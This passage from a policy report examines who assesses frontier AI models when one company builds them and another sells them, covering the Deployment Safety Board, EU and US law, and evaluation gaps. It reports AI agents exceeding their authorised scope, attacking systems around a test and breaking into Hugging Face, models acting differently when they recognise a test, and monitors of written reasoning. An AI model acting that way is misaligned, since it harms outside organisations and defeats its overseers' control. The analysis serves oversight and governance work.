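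The set-up of such an assessment would have strongly affected its result. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that customers get. A model that misbehaved in 50% of runs without them might do so in fewer than 0.5% of runs with them. Assessors who tested only the product version could easily conclude that the model was safe, even while colleagues were running it without those instructions and software.

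Anthropic's experience is the strongest evidence that existing assessments were not good enough. The company admits that its pre-release auditing did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking challenge with no permitted solution, to see whether the model gives up or looks elsewhere.

Testing for this behaviour can put outsiders at risk. In a separate cyber test, UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 live internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. The institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. A simulated internet is safer, but the results are harder to interpret because a model may recognise the test, as Astra often seems to. Models can also mistake real systems for a test, as Mythos 5 did.

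OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal alignment tests, Reuters reported in September. Stopping a release protects future users, but not the organisations whose systems a model can reach during testing.

### New rules for internal testing

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. It then paused some training for two weeks. When it published its new security rules in August, it said many Astra and cyber workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more isolated systems. High-risk tests no longer get direct or indirect internet access, apart from a restricted service for specific needs.

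OpenAI now also requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above uses tools in an evaluation or reinforcement learning. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one server to administrator access across several systems.

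OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning from the incident, so the next case may be harder to spot, especially in a model like Astra that writes down less of its reasoning. Staff also received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue, so the new rules on who can stop a test may matter as much as the monitor.

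According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused some training. It also paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own cyber evaluations. On 31 August it announced that outside evaluations would resume under new rules for the testing firms. It moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

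METR wants independent researchers to trace such behaviour to the training that caused it and to check whether the developer's fixes would work, The Decoder reports. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI has examined the training behind its research model, but METR's inquiry did not cover that work. Lawmakers in Congress stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

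OpenAI has also called for safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Requiring one before training would move the decision earlier than a release threshold does, and force a company to explain how it will contain a model it has not yet tested. But the agents' first messages to one another appeared during training, so a safety case that OpenAI wrote before the run and never updated would not have covered them.

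## Who assesses a model that one company builds and another sells

OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to contain their models in 2026, so it matters whether other companies that sell their models also check them. Microsoft sells OpenAI's GPT models through its Azure cloud, and Amazon sells Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Microsoft and OpenAI once created a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, to do such checks.

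### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described the board in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up its processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold needed a review before its first release or before either company built on it. For each review, staff wrote up the risks they had found, how they had reduced them, and the results of adversarial testing. They drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience with advanced models.

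In its own submission to the summit, OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above the threshold. In principle, each company could therefore block such deployments by the other. The board had no say over which models OpenAI trained. GPT-4 was the first model eligible for the board's review, and OpenAI used the lessons from that review in designing the Preparedness Framework.

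Microsoft was therefore using capability thresholds well before it published any in February 2025. The board may be part of the reason it was slow to write a framework, since the most capable models it sold already went through a joint review. But neither company's account gives the thresholds, so it is unclear whether they were based on dangerous abilities or only general ones.

Microsoft also reviewed each finished product separately. For the Bing chatbot, Microsoft and OpenAI together tested the underlying model by simulating attacks. Microsoft's testers then tested the chatbot itself over several rounds, some posing as attackers and others as ordinary users. On paper, a GPT model in a Microsoft product went through OpenAI's tests, the joint board and Microsoft's review, which is the most thorough arrangement that any developer and seller have described.

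Neither account lists the board's members, gives the number each company appointed or describes how the board settled disagreements. Those details would show whether either company could have blocked the other in practice.

### The trial in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that the company's safety protocols, including the board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. His main example, reported by The New York Times in 2024, was that Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that he was told Microsoft had not obtained approval from OpenAI's board. The board found out through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and he said it did nothing to stop a wider release.

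Microsoft's spokesperson Frank Shaw disputed this, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. That appears to conflict with Microsoft's own paper, which dates the joint board's processes to 2021.

Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, but his account has further support. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders. In her account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors. Altman had also told them that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later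 learned that it had approved only one.

The length of the trial may explain part of the disagreement. In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor, a news site, that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 using earlier models. Microsoft could have added GPT-4 later, and a spokesperson who knew only about the earlier stage might have denied the story in good faith. Even so, the denial was probably wrong.

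If Hagey's account is right, the board depended on each company to report its own deployments, and the seller didn't report its own. The seller was the one in a hurry, whereas people usually worry that in a split arrangement the developer will rush a model out and the seller will fail to notice.

The joint board may still meet, but it has left little public trace since then, and each company now presents its own process as the one that governs its models. In September 2024 OpenAI gave its own Safety and Security Committee the power to delay launches, according to Fortune (2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The other members Fortune names are a technology executive, a retired general and a former Sony lawyer, none from Microsoft. In November 2026 OpenAI described that committee and its internal Safety Advisory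 Group as the bodies that oversee its decisions on models. Microsoft's framework leaves decisions on the company's models to its executives.

### What the frameworks say about other companies' models

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework can apply to a third-party model in one clear case. Microsoft screens the model if Microsoft retrains it with more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Developers often keep the original figure secret, and when it is unknown Microsoft uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

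The fallback can be stricter than the main rule. If the original developer used 3 × 10^26 operations, a third of that is 10^26, which is 30 times the fallback figure. But both rules cover only modifications that come close to a rebuild. Suppose a team trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens of examples in which it answers dangerous questions. By the rule of thumb for estimating training compute, that takes 6 × 10^18 operations, less than 1/500,000 of the fallback figure. A run of that size could be enough to weaken a model's refusals.

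Microsoft's framework almost certainly doesn't cover an unmodified GPT or Claude model, because Microsoft describes it as covering its own most advanced models. Microsoft also screens any model "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws". This could be read to include every leading model on Azure, but those laws mostly place their requirements on the developer. Microsoft's general AI governance programme still applies to everything it deploys.

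Amazon's framework covers only "frontier models developed by Amazon" and has no rule for retraining. If Amazon heavily retrained a version of Claude, it could argue either that it had developed the resulting model or that Anthropic had.

Amazon's security work also matters for models trained by other companies, because a cloud company has to protect the weights of any model it hosts. Amazon's threat intelligence, trust and safety, and insider-threat teams are building ways to track skilled attackers who try to get around the protections on AI models, and the company plans to share what it learns with other developers.

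### Checks before a sale

Microsoft checks GPT models before it sells them. In 2024 it reviewed and red-teamed every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, its own family of small models, according to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out 67 operations that year across these models and Copilot products.

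That is more than five operations a month, which can't leave much time for each model. Hong and colleagues' controlled trial in biology took eight weeks. Microsoft's team is more likely to have tested safeguards and looked for harmful output than to have measured the most a model could do.

In 2023, Microsoft already planned to divide the work this way. It was arranging for outside experts to test for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but only in highly capable models that it might train itself. For Llama 2, a Meta model that it hosted, Microsoft turned on content filters by default.

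Microsoft does not appear to have claimed that it reviews Claude the way it reviews GPT models. Amazon does not appear to have published its own catastrophic-risk tests of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Both may run such tests privately, or consider reading the developer's system card enough.

### Who sees the misuse

When another company sells a model, the developer may be unable to see how people use it. Microsoft monitors its services for abuse, and it has long told customers of the Azure OpenAI Service that OpenAI cannot see their prompts. Amazon Bedrock does not store or review prompts. If this applies to Claude as well as to Amazon's own Nova models, neither Amazon nor Anthropic can read an attacker's prompts afterward.

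If GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, had bought Claude through a cloud service that stored no conversations, the cloud company would have seen a customer sending several requests a second, as many legitimate customers do. Anthropic might not have seen any of the conversations.

OpenAI now says it monitors its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings. It is unclear whether this monitoring covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft and Amazon sell. An automated monitor could run on the seller's servers and send the developer only its alerts, which would protect customers' privacy better than sending whole conversations. But it could miss an attack spread over many sessions.

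### Products that combine two companies' models

Some products use models from more than one developer. Microsoft's MDASH, for instance, sends its hardest security tasks to GPT-5.4 and the rest to a Microsoft model. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* recognises that linking models and tools expands the range of risks.

Two models used together can be more dangerous than either one separately. Suppose model A finds a serious flaw in 60% of programs but cannot exploit the flaws it finds. Model B finds a flaw in only 5% of programs but can exploit half of the flaws it is given. Alone, A succeeds against no programs and B against 2.5%. Together they succeed against 30%. Both models would fall below a 20% threshold, but an attacker who connected them would exceed it.

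Neither developer is well placed to discover this. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 before Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, so it could not have tested the two together before releasing its own model. Microsoft could have. Under its framework, testers are supposed to connect a model to whatever tools would bring out its full ability, and another company's model could count as a tool. But that instruction applies only in the deeper assessment of models that show frontier capabilities.

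In practice the company that builds the product has to test the combination. Microsoft has security experts who can do this for MDASH, but a 40-person firm that connects two models through a cloud service probably has none, and its contract with the cloud company won't provide any.

### How the law assigns the duty

The European Union's AI Act places the main duties on a model's provider, normally the company that developed it and put it on the European market. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do.

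The code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, but signing commits each company to assess only the models for which it is the provider, so it doesn't oblige Microsoft to assess Claude.

The European Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Microsoft's framework uses the same fraction. The rule is a sensible way to decide who should write the documentation, because it keeps small firms that only fine-tune a model from having to file as its developer. It is a poor measure of danger, because a modification that takes little computation can remove safeguards that were expensive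 to build.

The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so when those rules take effect, the software firm that makes the hiring assistant will have to manage the product's risks, including discrimination. The Act therefore divides the work much as companies have divided their two safety functions, with the developer responsible for catastrophic risk and the software firm responsible for how its product treats applicants. A cloud company that only passes the model along has few duties for either kind of risk.

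California's frontier AI law applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of them must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely but allows 72 hours to report incidents.

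Under both state laws, Microsoft and Amazon could owe duties for large models that they train, but not for a GPT or Claude model that they only sell. This complicates incident reporting, because the developer must report an incident but may learn of one on another company's cloud only after that company does.

Illinois will add audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer keeps the promises in its framework, which SaferAI's scores can't measure. The audit would not cover the seller's part unless it extends to the cloud services through which customers reach the model.

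The developers have partly accepted responsibility beyond the models they sell themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (Microsoft's has the same name) covers foreseeable risks of severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of OpenAI's most advanced models, and this wording isn't limited to models OpenAI sells directly. But OpenAI can't test safeguards that another company has configured or investigate conversations it never receives.

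### Government testers and embedded assessors

Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models from several developers. The US center, under an earlier name, signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. UC Today's *The New Standard* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI have since backed government-led testing too. Microsoft also plans to work through an international network of government testers.

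These arrangements are voluntary. Neither body can order a company to hold back a model, and the developer largely controls what access they get before release. Their tests are useful because they don't depend on the developer's judgement. The best example is UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra, whose findings on the model's conduct were less reassuring than OpenAI's own.

In its statement in the UC Today article, UK AISI calls for collaboration with companies "developing and deploying" frontier AI, which could include sellers. But the tests published so far mainly concern a model as the developer supplies it. To find out what an Azure customer could get out of Astra, a tester would have to repeat some of the work with Microsoft's filters and permissions in place.

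Outside assessors have also begun working more closely with the developer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried.

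Apollo's access to OpenAI is much deeper than any seller is likely to get, and includes partly trained models, training data and conversations with researchers, but the conditions are restrictive. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that this falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. The first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they won't show how a model behaves on another company's cloud.

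### Astra on Azure, party by party

OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra through Azure and Bedrock as well as directly. Suppose the software firm builds its hiring assistant on Astra and buys access through Azure. The table shows who checks for each risk.

"Checked" means the party has published evidence of a relevant test. "Assumed" means the party probably does some checking, or relies on someone else's, but has published no result for this model. "Empty" means no one in that position appears to check. The software firm is hypothetical, so its column shows what such a firm would normally do.

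| Risk | Developer (OpenAI) | Seller (Microsoft) | Customer (software firm) | Government testers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Checked | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Help with cyberattacks | Checked | Assumed | Assumed | Checked |
| The model exceeding its instructions | Checked | Assumed | Assumed | Checked |
| Safeguards that fail as configured on Azure | Assumed | Assumed | Empty | Empty |
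| Instructions hidden in a CV | Checked | Assumed | Assumed | Empty |
| Ranking men and women unequally | Empty | Empty | Assumed | Empty |
| An attacker among the assistant's users | Empty | Assumed | Empty | Empty |
| Added danger from a second company's model | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. For example, OpenAI used a public benchmark to test for hidden instructions, and the firm's application form could be easier or harder to attack. Microsoft may well have tested Astra, but its column has no "checked" entry because its claim to red-team every major GPT model dates from 2024 and did not include results for each model.

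The first three rows cover the classic catastrophic risks and have no empty cells. The last three rows have ten of the table's 13 empty cells. One of these rows covers ordinary discrimination, which OpenAI's system card for Astra leaves out and which the firm may not know how to measure. The risks in the other two depend on the product, so a developer can't fully test for them in advance.

"Assumed" can be a dangerous entry if each company assumes that another has done the testing. The firm might think that Microsoft checked the Azure filters against OpenAI's weapons tests. Microsoft might consider OpenAI's safeguards sufficient when OpenAI had tested them only on its own service. Each company could follow its own rules, and an attack that works could still go untested.

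### The case for leaving it to the developer

Only the developer can easily test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did in its hardest biology tests of Astra. Giving every seller such a version would create more copies for someone to steal.

A single assessment also protects the customers of every company that sells the model. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept the model from Azure and Bedrock customers as well as its own. If each cloud company had to repeat the tests, the same few specialists in weapons and cybersecurity would spend their time confirming one another's results. A regulator can also hold one company to account more easily than three that each did a third of the work.

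Microsoft's and Amazon's records support this argument. Amazon's cyber tests of Nova Premier did not separate tasks the model refused from tasks it could not do, even though Amazon had trained the model. Both companies would probably find it harder to elicit the full ability of a model someone else had built.

### The case for a second check

Developers make mistakes in testing and have commercial reasons to believe good results. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A second assessor might have taken those signs more seriously, but it would have needed access to the internal tests.

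The value of a second check depends on how much it differs from the first. Suppose a developer misses the danger in 10 of every 100 dangerous models. A second team using its own methods might catch half of those, leaving five. If it instead reran the developer's benchmarks on the same release version, it might catch only one, leaving nine, for most of the cost of an independent check.

Sellers aren't especially independent either. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and both earn money whenever a customer uses the models. The reported trial in India is a reason to doubt that a seller will restrain a developer. Government testers have no such financial stake. In 2023, Microsoft itself supported a licensing system for highly capable models that would let regulators see developers' evaluations.

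The seller does have information that no one else has. It sets the filters, knows which customers have permission to loosen them, and may be the only company able to see an attack under way. This is a reason to give it a narrower duty than repeating the developer's weapons tests. It would rerun the developer's safeguard tests on its own configuration, pass on serious signs of misuse, and tell the developer when it combines the model with another. Microsoft already has the staff and tools for much of this.

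Passing on signs of misuse would be the hardest part, particularly for Amazon, because a seller that doesn't store or review prompts would have to start examining them, at least automatically. Some of its customers may have chosen the service because it doesn't examine their prompts.
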